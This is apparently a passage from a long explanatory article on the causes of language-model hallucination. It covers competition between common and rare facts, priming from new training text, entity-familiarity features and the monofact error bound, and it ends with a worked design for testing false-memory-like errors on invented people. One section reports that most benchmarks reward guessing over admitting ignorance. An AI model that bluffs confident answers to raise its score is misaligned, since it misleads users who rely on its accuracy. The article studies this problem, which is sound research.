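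The penalty used in training may explain this. Suppose a model has learned only how common the two answers are. With two Dubai statements for each Istanbul one, its average penalty is 0.64, and it can remove all of that by learning which event goes with which city. At a hundred to one, learning this can reduce the average penalty by at most 0.06, so training puts little pressure on the model to learn the exception.

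The effect was also stronger when the common and rare statements shared longer wording, and when the model was larger. The result for size is surprising because larger models usually store more facts. It may hold only for a small training set with a fixed imbalance, because a larger model trained on ordinary text can also store more of the rare statements.

Some of the paper's most striking examples are not about memory. When asked about a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, GPT-4o gave it a 50 per cent chance of being alive if the description was long enough. The word "dead" was in the prompt, so the model failed to use information in its prompt. The Dubai experiment is better evidence about parametric knowledge.

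It is less clear how many everyday errors come from displacement. According to *Popular but Wrong* (2025), between 40 and 70 per cent of models' wrong answers named something more popular than the correct answer. This is weak evidence of displacement, because we would expect about half if right and wrong answers were equally popular on average, and more than half if models mostly fail on questions with obscure answers, as they do. A more direct measure is how often the training text mentions an answer together with the subject of the question. Only 20 to 40 per cent of the wrong answers appeared with the subject more often than the correct answer did, so most of the errors did not involve a more frequent association of this kind.

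Misleading associations can also make a model less likely to say that it doesn't know. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), researchers trained models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people. The stronger the accidental correlations in the training data, the less often the models gave that answer, and the fewer facts they recalled about familiar people. The effect was similar in models with a billion weights and models with a tenth as many.

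### New text that spreads into other answers

In psychology, *priming* is when exposure to one thing influences how someone responds to a related thing soon afterwards. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, found that training a model's weights can have a similar effect. They trained a model on a fanciful passage about hurricanes, which said people associate joy with the colour vermilion. Afterwards, the model also used "vermilion" for the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin.

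The team repeated the experiment with 1,320 passages, one at a time. Each passage contained one of twelve keywords, such as *vermilion*, *Guatemala* or *electrician*. It replaced one of the eight texts in each training step for 20 to 40 steps in a row. To measure the spread, the team divided the keyword's probability after training by its probability before, and averaged this ratio over unrelated sentences about the same theme. A score of 10 means the keyword became ten times as probable on average.

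The amount of spread was predictable before training from the probability the model gave the keyword in the passage. There was very little spread when that probability was above about 0.001, and much more when it was lower. This held for models from the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama families.

Each keyword appeared in 110 passages, and the team used the same test sentences for all of them, so the keyword's starting probability in those sentences was the same. The pattern still appeared among passages with the same keyword, which suggests that it isn't an artefact of a rare word like *vermilion* having more room to become ten times as probable than a common word like *purple*. More likely, a surprising passage requires larger changes to the weights before the model has learned it, and these changes also affect other sentences.

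The errors depend partly on meaning, as human memory errors do. Training on *vermilion* affected sentences about colours much more than sentences about countries or jobs. Sun and colleagues also compare the role of surprise to findings that surprising events trigger the brain to store new memories.

This prediction therefore holds for the weights, at least under heavy repetition. Ordinary training rarely shows a model the same odd passage dozens of times in a row, but updating a model with a few new documents may come closer to this. The team offers two remedies, which reduced the spread by 50 to 95 per cent. One rewrites the passage to lead up to the surprising word more gradually, and the other discards the largest changes to the weights.

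### Familiar names and missing facts

People in the fan experiments accepted some recombined pairs because both names were familiar. A model would fail similarly if it answered a question because the name was familiar, even though it had not learned the fact. Adam Kalai's birthday may be an example. He has written many research papers, so a model could easily have learned his name and field without learning when he was born.

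Models have an internal signal for whether a name is familiar. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for it in Gemma 2 with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into a small number of active features. They asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features were active almost only for known names, and others almost only for unknown ones. One of the features for unknown names responded to the invented Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine" but not to "Yellow Submarine". The same features worked for all four kinds of name.

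The researchers then changed these features while the chat version of the model answered questions. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma model refuse almost every question about unknown names, and even a question about a famous basketball player. Removing that feature from the model greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" feature made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The "unknown" feature also weakened the parts of the model that normally retrieve facts about a name.

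So familiarity affects whether a model answers, and artificially induced familiarity can make it hallucinate. The experiment does not show how often this happens naturally. The team left out names about which the model got just one fact right, and we would most expect these hallucinations with such partly known names.

Later work separates familiarity from knowledge more clearly. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) studied Bielik, a family of Polish language models. Even in the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion weights, a simple probe could distinguish famous names from invented ones almost perfectly. But that model often added invented details when it answered questions about the famous names, so recognising a name was not enough to get the facts right. These errors fell steeply as model size increased to 11 billion weights. The probe's signal also can't be used to determine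 whether someone exists, because real but obscure people and invented people received fairly similar scores.

Models also do not automatically use the familiarity signal to withhold answers. The Bielik models, whatever their size, hardly ever declined to answer when they should have. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) adds that researchers can use such a signal to suppress refusals as easily as to cause them.

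A model can also invent facts about names it does not recognise at all. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) compared real inventors with made-up ones, such as Halvard Kessler, in Phi-2, a small model. For real names, the model's activations pointed to relevant words, such as "alternating current" for Tesla. For made-up names, they pointed only to fragments of the name. The model still gave specific, confident answers about both. False familiarity may explain why a model that usually declines to answer will answer about some names, but a model that never learned to decline can hallucinate without it.

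### Errors from facts seen only once

Kalai and his colleagues explain invented birthdays without appealing to memory. Kalai and Vempala first set out the argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends it to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

Suppose a model's training text contains a very large number of statements about birthdays, and 20 per cent of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. If we remove one statement at random, the chance that the rest of the text never mentions this person's birthday is 20 per cent. A new question from the same source is much like the removed statement, so about 20 per cent of new questions should also concern a birthday that the model has never seen. The method goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen exactly once to estimate the chance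 that the next item will be new.

If nothing else in the text gives a clue to the date, the model can only guess, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. A model that imitates its training text will usually give a date anyway. It should therefore be wrong on almost 20 per cent of birthday questions. The exact result is that, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*,

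where *s* is the share of statements that are the only one about their subject, *N* is the total number of statements and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is. With *s* at 20 per cent and *δ* at zero, a million statements guarantee an error rate of only 7.7 per cent, while a hundred million guarantee 18 per cent. With a thousand, the formula gives a negative number and guarantees nothing.

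The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors and that each fact can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect even more hallucinations when these assumptions fail. The proof also assumes that the questions come from the same distribution as the training text, and that the answers are random, so that one person's birthday reveals nothing about another's. The randomness assumption is reasonable for birthdays but less so for birthplaces, since a Norwegian name makes Bergen more likely than Lima.

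In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) studied cases where some unseen statements are more likely to be true than others. They trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences. Models trained on data with a larger share of facts seen only once made more correct new proposals. Such data seems to make a model more likely to produce statements that were not in its training data, which leads to discoveries in fields with useful patterns but to errors when the facts follow no such pattern, as with people's birthdays.

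The bound applies to models before developers train them to behave as assistants, and a model can avoid it by being badly calibrated. For example, a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database and outputs "I don't know" for all others never hallucinates. The bound therefore doesn't explain why hallucinations survive later training, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to how developers score their models.

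Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday then earns an average of 1/365 of a point, which is more than "I don't know" earns. Of the ten popular tests the paper examines, nine give no credit for admitting ignorance. The paper proposes deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer and stating the threshold *t* in the instructions. A model that is right with probability *p* then has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) points, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point, and a random guess at a birthday loses 0.99 points on average.

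This argument is about incentives, so it applies to students as well as models, whatever their memories are like. It does not show how much of the problem comes from scoring.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested whether models hallucinate more when more of their training facts appear only once. They trained very simple models, which choose each item from the one before it, on facts about films. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the share of the models' statements that were false rose from about 0 to 50 per cent. Larger neural networks trained on invented biographies also hallucinated more when more of the biographies appeared only once.

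They also found a way to reduce hallucinations without changing that share. In a small model called T5, they repeated 5 per cent of the biographies ten times near the end of training, and false statements fell by about 40 per cent. But they measured this while the model was writing biographies freely, and a model that mostly repeats the facts it has learned best will make fewer false statements without having learned any more. When they asked it for particular facts, its accuracy was about the same after the repetition, while ordinary training would have kept slowly improving it.

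### A case where the explanations differ

The statistical bound and competition between facts both predict errors on an obscure birthday, because the training text rarely mentions the date and better-known dates may compete with it. Their predictions differ when a rival fact becomes more common but the original fact is mentioned just as often as before. If facts compete, the model should get the original fact wrong more often. The statistical bound gives no reason to expect more errors, because the share of facts seen only once does not rise.

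The Dubai experiment is close to this case. Zhang and colleagues increased the number of rival statements while keeping a single statement of the rare fact, and errors increased. This is good evidence that competition contributes to errors, but it does not refute the bound, which sets only a minimum error rate. The experiment also violates the assumption that answers are random, because "Dubai" was right for most of the events.

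Zhang and colleagues also claim that more common facts can displace even fairly common ones. Their experiment does not test this, because the rare fact appeared only once in the training set. They give some suggestive examples from OLMo, whose training text is public. When they asked it for outstanding male nurses, its answers included a footballer and a woman, although they counted 5,124 mentions of the less common combination in the training text, against 112,177 of the more common one. But this is one of a few chosen prompts, and even if the text often mentions male nurses, it may contain little about any particular one.

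Missing information is also a poor explanation for errors about facts that a model knows. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. Across eight set-ups with models from four companies, between 2.5 and 37.2 per cent of the choices were wrong. In many of these cases, the model answered the relevant questions about each scientist correctly when asked them separately. The team attributes the errors to strong associations. For example, a model may choose Einstein when a prompt mentions relativity, even if the prompt describes someone who did not formulate the theory. However, a model that overlooks the word "not" would make the same mistake, so the result is stronger evidence against missing knowledge than for competition between memories.

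The repeated biographies also test the competition explanation, because repetition makes some facts more dominant without changing how many others appear only once. If facts compete, the model should get more of the other facts wrong. In the T5 models, however, repetition late in training reduced false statements. In two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, late repetition increased them, and early repetition reduced them by 8 to 10 per cent. Miao and Kearns suggest that the difference comes from how the two kinds of model process text, but they did not test this. Neither explanation predicts this effect of timing.

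The explanations also differ on which wrong answer to expect. The bound concerns how often a model is wrong and treats all 364 wrong birthdays alike. Competition predicts that the wrong answer will often be the right answer to a similar but more common question. A reader who suspects an error about a little-known chemist can therefore check whether the model's answer is true of a more famous chemist with a similar name. If it is, competition is a plausible cause. If the answer fits nobody and changes between attempts, the model was probably guessing.

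## Design a test of a memory prediction on stored facts

Published DRM tests on language models put the word list in the prompt, so the results depend on how well the model processes the prompt. To test stored facts, researchers have to put the equivalent of the list in the training text and keep relevant information out of the prompt. They can do this using facts about invented people.

Suppose a model trains on several texts about a woman called Tavik Morrun. She scrubs her hands for five minutes before work, complains about the lights in the operating theatre, and keeps a blunt scalpel that her first teacher gave her. The texts never use the word *surgeon*. The test checks whether the model later reports that its training text called her a surgeon, much as the students at Rice reported hearing *sleep*.

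### Write down the finding and its cause

In the DRM task, people who study a list of related words later accept a related word that was not on the list about as often as the words they studied. One explanation is that the person thinks of the missing word by association and then mistakes where it came from. Another, fuzzy-trace theory, is that the word fits the gist of the list, which the person remembers even without the exact words. In both explanations, the related words make the missing word seem right, and the person wrongly concludes that it was on the list. The analogy therefore predicts that the clues will make a model more likely to accept that Morrun is a surgeon, and that the model will then wrongly report that a text stated it. If only the first happens, the model has learned an association but has not made a DRM error.

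People may not make this error with biographies, which are quite different from lists of single words. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (Ivanova, 2023) recommends testing people on the same items as the model whenever nobody has done so before. If people who read about Morrun don't later falsely remember the word *surgeon*, a model that also avoids the error is not evidence against the analogy.

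Choosing a modest name for the result in advance also helps. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, suggests labels that describe the measured behaviour. For example, calling the result "acceptance of unstated occupations" rather than "false memory" avoids assuming the conclusion.

### Invent people the model cannot know

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) used real facts and checked which ones Google's PaLM 2 already knew. They collected 170 answers from the model to each question, using ten different sets of worked examples, and classed a fact as unknown if every answer was wrong. The check worked well, since the model answered at most 3.2 per cent of the unknown questions correctly even after further training on other facts.

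The method suits occupations less well, because a model can guess them. When the team asked what work Scott McGrew does, the model's most probable answers included film director and actor, but the correct answer, journalist, appeared among its random samples. The team classed this fact as weakly known, though a lucky guess would produce the same result. If a model answers "surgeon" 1 per cent of the time for any unfamiliar name, the word has about an 82 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 170 independent answers.

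A bigger problem with real people is that the original training text may state their occupation, and the second part of the prediction depends on it never doing so. Invented names avoid this, as did the random strings Krasheninnikov and colleagues used. The names should not hint at a job, as *Quill* might for a writer, or closely resemble real names, because training on them can then make a model lose facts it had learned.

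Gekhman and colleagues considered using invented facts but decided against it. They argue that in most real cases a model has already been trained on the name and lacks only the fact, so learning about a new name may be different. Attaching a false fact to a real name would not solve this, because it might replace old knowledge instead of adding to it. A result for Morrun therefore applies only to unfamiliar names until someone repeats the test with real but obscure people.

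Invented names still need checking before training. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* that their models could already answer about 4 to 6 per cent of questions about supposedly new facts, and they excluded these cases from their later analysis. The original model should choose "surgeon" for Morrun no more often than for other invented people.

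### Write the texts and train the model

The example uses twenty occupations and 600 people, with ten people for each occupation in each of three groups:

| Group | What the texts contain | What the group measures |
|---|---|---|
| Clues, 200 people | Twelve clues to an occupation that no text names | How often the model accepts an occupation that was only suggested |
| Unrelated, 200 people | Twelve details about pets, holidays and houses | How often it accepts an occupation without any clues |
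| Stated, 200 people | Similar unrelated details, plus a sentence naming the occupation | How often it accepts an occupation it really read |

The model answers questions about the same twenty occupations for all three groups, so the clue group differs from the unrelated group only in having clues, and the stated group differs from the unrelated group only in having the statement. Researchers should assign the names to groups at random.

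A clue can be too explicit. "She removes appendixes for a living" practically states the occupation, so a model could reasonably report that the text stated it. Searching for the word and its synonyms will not catch such clues, so someone has to read the texts. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, trained models on 300 questions and answers describing invented chatbots, and inspected them by hand to check that none contained an example of the behaviour they planned to test.

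The original model can help with this check. With the texts about Morrun in its prompt, it should name her occupation as surgeon and also report that no text states it. If it can't name the occupation, the clues are too weak. If it can't report that the occupation is unstated, the clues may be too strong or the question may be unclear. O'Neill and colleagues used a similar comparison to find the range their results should fall in. Their original model answered 4 per cent of questions about invented facts without help, and 91 per cent with the fact in the prompt.

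The training can follow *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025), which presented invented events in news articles, blog posts, encyclopedia entries and other formats, then mixed these documents into ordinary web text so that they made up 5 per cent of the total. At 50 or 100 per cent, the models seemed only to memorise the documents. Training on lists of the invented facts improved the models' answers least. Varied texts also did better than repeated statements in experiments by O'Neill and colleagues.

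Deciding when to stop training is harder. Gekhman and colleagues found that PaLM 2 learned unknown facts much more slowly than facts it already partly knew, and that it hallucinated more as it learned them. They trained one version only on unknown facts. At the best point in training, this version correctly answered 95.6 per cent of the questions that the original model had always got right. After fifty passes through the training text, it got only 55.8 per cent of them right.

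If the researchers stop training too early, the model may not have learned the clues, and if they stop too late, it may give unfounded answers about everyone. They can save a copy of the model at several points and ask each copy about the clues themselves, such as what Morrun's first teacher gave her. They can also measure how much damage the training has done by asking each copy a few hundred questions about real facts.

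### Empty the context and ask two questions

The researchers then start a new conversation, with web search and saved notes turned off, and ask one of two questions:

1. Is it true that Tavik Morrun is a surgeon?
2. Did any text in your training state that Tavik Morrun is a surgeon?

Each question needs its own conversation, because the answer to one could influence the other.

The second question corresponds to the DRM test. Morrun has no real occupation, so accepting that she is a surgeon can't be an error in the way that giving a wrong birthday is. But a report that a text described her as a surgeon is definitely false.

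Chat models may refuse to answer the second question on the grounds that they can't inspect their training text, or they may answer it but fail to distinguish the stated group from the unrelated group. In either case, the researchers could use other invented people to train the model to report what its training text stated. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used extra training of this kind to get a model to report when it had learned a name. The examples should include people with stated occupations and people with unrelated details. They should leave out people with clues, because including them would teach the model how to answer the test.

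The researchers could add an open question, such as what Morrun does for a living. According to *The Future of Facts* (2026), models become able to recall facts and to recognise them at different points in training, so a model might pass one kind of test and fail the other. The researchers should decide beforehand whether answers such as "heart surgeon" and "doctor" count. Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 answers that did not exactly match the expected one and found that ten were paraphrases or differed only in how specific they were.

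### Vary the wording and repeat the training

The test needs more than one wording of its prompts. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave models statements that contradicted what they had learned about capital cities and other facts. Rephrasing the question alone could change how often a model relied on its memorised knowledge by up to 80 percentage points. de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, combined three paraphrases of their instructions with ten layouts to get thirty versions of each test.

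Half of the wordings should reverse the meaning of "yes", for example by asking whether it is false that Morrun is a surgeon. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found that models tended to answer "no", whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing, whereas people tend to agree with whatever a survey asks. With half of the wordings reversed, a model that always answers "no" will reject the occupation in half of them and accept it in the other half for every group, so the groups will not differ.

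The training also needs repeating, because the order of the texts and other chance details affect what a model learns. For example, one experiment in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), a study of how models combine scattered evidence, used ten separately trained copies of GPT-3.5, each with different invented names, paraphrases and training order.

### Score both the answers and the probabilities

For each person, the researchers count the occupation as accepted if the model accepts it under more than half of the wordings. They also record the probability the model gives to accepting it, compared with rejecting it. If clues raise this probability from 0.10 to 0.40, the most likely answer is still "no", so a count of answers will not show the change. The log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), rise from −2.2 to −0.4.

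de Langis and colleagues saw such a hidden effect when they asked models to respond to the middle letter in a row. Even when the models answered correctly, they tended to give the right answer a lower probability if the neighbouring letters called for a different response.

If the clues change the probabilities but not the answers, a user wouldn't notice the effect. This would be weaker support for the prediction than a change in the answers, because the DRM result is about what people accept.

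### Work out the gap

All the results for Morrun and the other people here are invented. Suppose that when asked whether the occupation is true, the model accepts it for 124 of the 200 people with clues and 70 of the 200 with unrelated details. That is 62 per cent against 35 per cent, a gap of 27 points. The 95 per cent interval is

0.27 ± 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38/200 + 0.35 × 0.65/200) = 0.27 ± 0.094,

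or about 18 to 36 points. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the gap.

This calculation treats each person as one independent result. If the researchers had asked about each person in ten wordings and counted 2,000 answers per group, the interval would have shrunk to about 24 to 30 points, even though they had tested no additional people. Lin calls this mistake pseudoreplication. O'Neill and colleagues avoided it by resampling whole facts rather than individual questions when they calculated their intervals.

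The 200 people are not fully independent either, because ten in each group share an occupation. If results for people with the same occupation have a correlation of 0.05, the interval widens by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.05), or about 1.2, and runs from 16 to 38 points.

One training run also doesn't show how much the result varies between runs. Suppose five runs, each with newly invented people, give gaps of 27, 24, 31, 19 and 29 points. The average is 26, and an interval based on the differences between runs goes from about 20 to 32.

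### Other explanations for the gap

A gap of 27 points on the first question could have several causes. Their patterns might look like this, with each cell giving the percentages accepted for the clue, unrelated and stated groups, in that order:

| Explanation | Is it true? | Was it stated? | Is it true? (untrained copy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A DRM-like error | 62, 35, 80 | 58, 20, 60 | 30, 30, 30 |
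| A sound inference | 62, 35, 80 | 22, 20, 60 | 30, 30, 30 |
| A habit of saying yes | 62, 60, 63 | 61, 60, 62 | 60, 60, 60 |
| A guess from the wording | 62, 35, 36 | 60, 34, 35 | 62, 35, 36 |

A tendency to say yes affects all the groups alike, so it can't produce the 27-point gap by itself. It may well be part of why the model accepts 35 per cent of occupations without any clues.

A guess based on the wording would also appear in the untrained copy, since that copy gets the same questions. Such guesses might occur if, by chance, more of the names in the clue group sounded like surgeons' names. Ivanova describes a well-known common-sense test in which models had to work out what a pronoun referred to. The models still did better than chance after researchers removed the part of the sentence needed to answer, so they must have been using other hints.

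The untrained copy is good for detecting hints but a poor baseline for measuring the size of the effect. *Connecting the Dots* warns that untrained models often refuse to answer such questions, which makes the trained model look better than it should. Training on invented material can also improve answers about things the material never mentioned. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained a model on two-thirds of their invented events, it improved almost as much on multiple-choice questions about the other third. Further training on web text alone did not have this effect. The unrelated group is a better baseline because its results come from the same trained model.

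Sound inference is the hardest explanation to rule out, because models can draw good conclusions from facts scattered across their training text. In *Connecting the Dots*, GPT-3.5 was trained on the distances between known cities and a place called "City 50337". It could then often identify the place as Paris, or name its country, although no training text had done so. Because these answers were correct, they would not count as false memories. A model that concludes from twelve clues that Morrun is a surgeon has made much the same kind of inference.

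The second question helps separate inference from a source error, but a model might treat both questions as the same. To check this, researchers can ask about facts that follow with certainty from the texts but are not stated in them. For example, if the texts give Morrun's year of birth as 1971, she was over 18 in 1995, although no text mentions it. A model that reports this as stated probably does the same with everything it treats as true, so its answer about the occupation is not evidence of a specific DRM-like error.

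The researchers can also add people whose descriptions contain associations with an occupation but no good evidence that they hold it. One person might live opposite a hospital, have a brother who is a surgeon, and collect antique scalpels. A careful reader would not conclude that this person is a surgeon. If the model's answers still confirm that the person is a surgeon and that a text stated this, association is a better explanation than inference.

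### Results that would count against the analogy

The pattern expected from sound inference would be the clearest evidence against the prediction, provided that people who read the same texts do make the error. The model would accept the occupation as true because of the clues, and it would recognise occupations that the texts stated. But it would report that the texts stated the occupation for only 22 per cent of the clue group, compared with 20 per cent of the unrelated group. With 200 people in each group, the interval for that difference is about −6 to 10 points. For the students at Rice who did arithmetic before the test, the difference between lures from lists they had heard and those from lists they had not heard was 56 points.

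If the pattern for a DRM-like error appeared instead, it would support the prediction, but not the idea that models and people make the error for the same reason. To support that claim, Lin would need direct evidence about the mechanism, such as whether changing the parts of the model thought to be responsible changes the error as predicted.

If the model can't distinguish stated occupations from unstated ones even after extra training, the test can't show whether clues cause source errors, because the model would lack the ability that a DRM lure is supposed to disrupt.

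A result in which clues make no difference to either question is also hard to interpret, because the model may have learned every clue without connecting them. In experiments by Dai and colleagues, models recalled at least 97 per cent of newly learned facts but answered only 5 to 18 per cent of questions that required chaining two of those facts. Copying the model's internal representation of a name from one layer to another raised this to between 18 and 54 per cent. The team used the correct answers to choose the most effective layers, so this is an upper limit, but it suggests that the model had much of the information and was not using it.

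Before counting such a result against the analogy, the researchers should check that the model can combine the clues for some other purpose. They could ask whether Morrun is more likely to work in a hospital or a courthouse. If the model reliably chooses the hospital but is no more likely to accept "surgeon" for Morrun than for someone with unrelated details, it has formed an association from the clues without making the predicted error.
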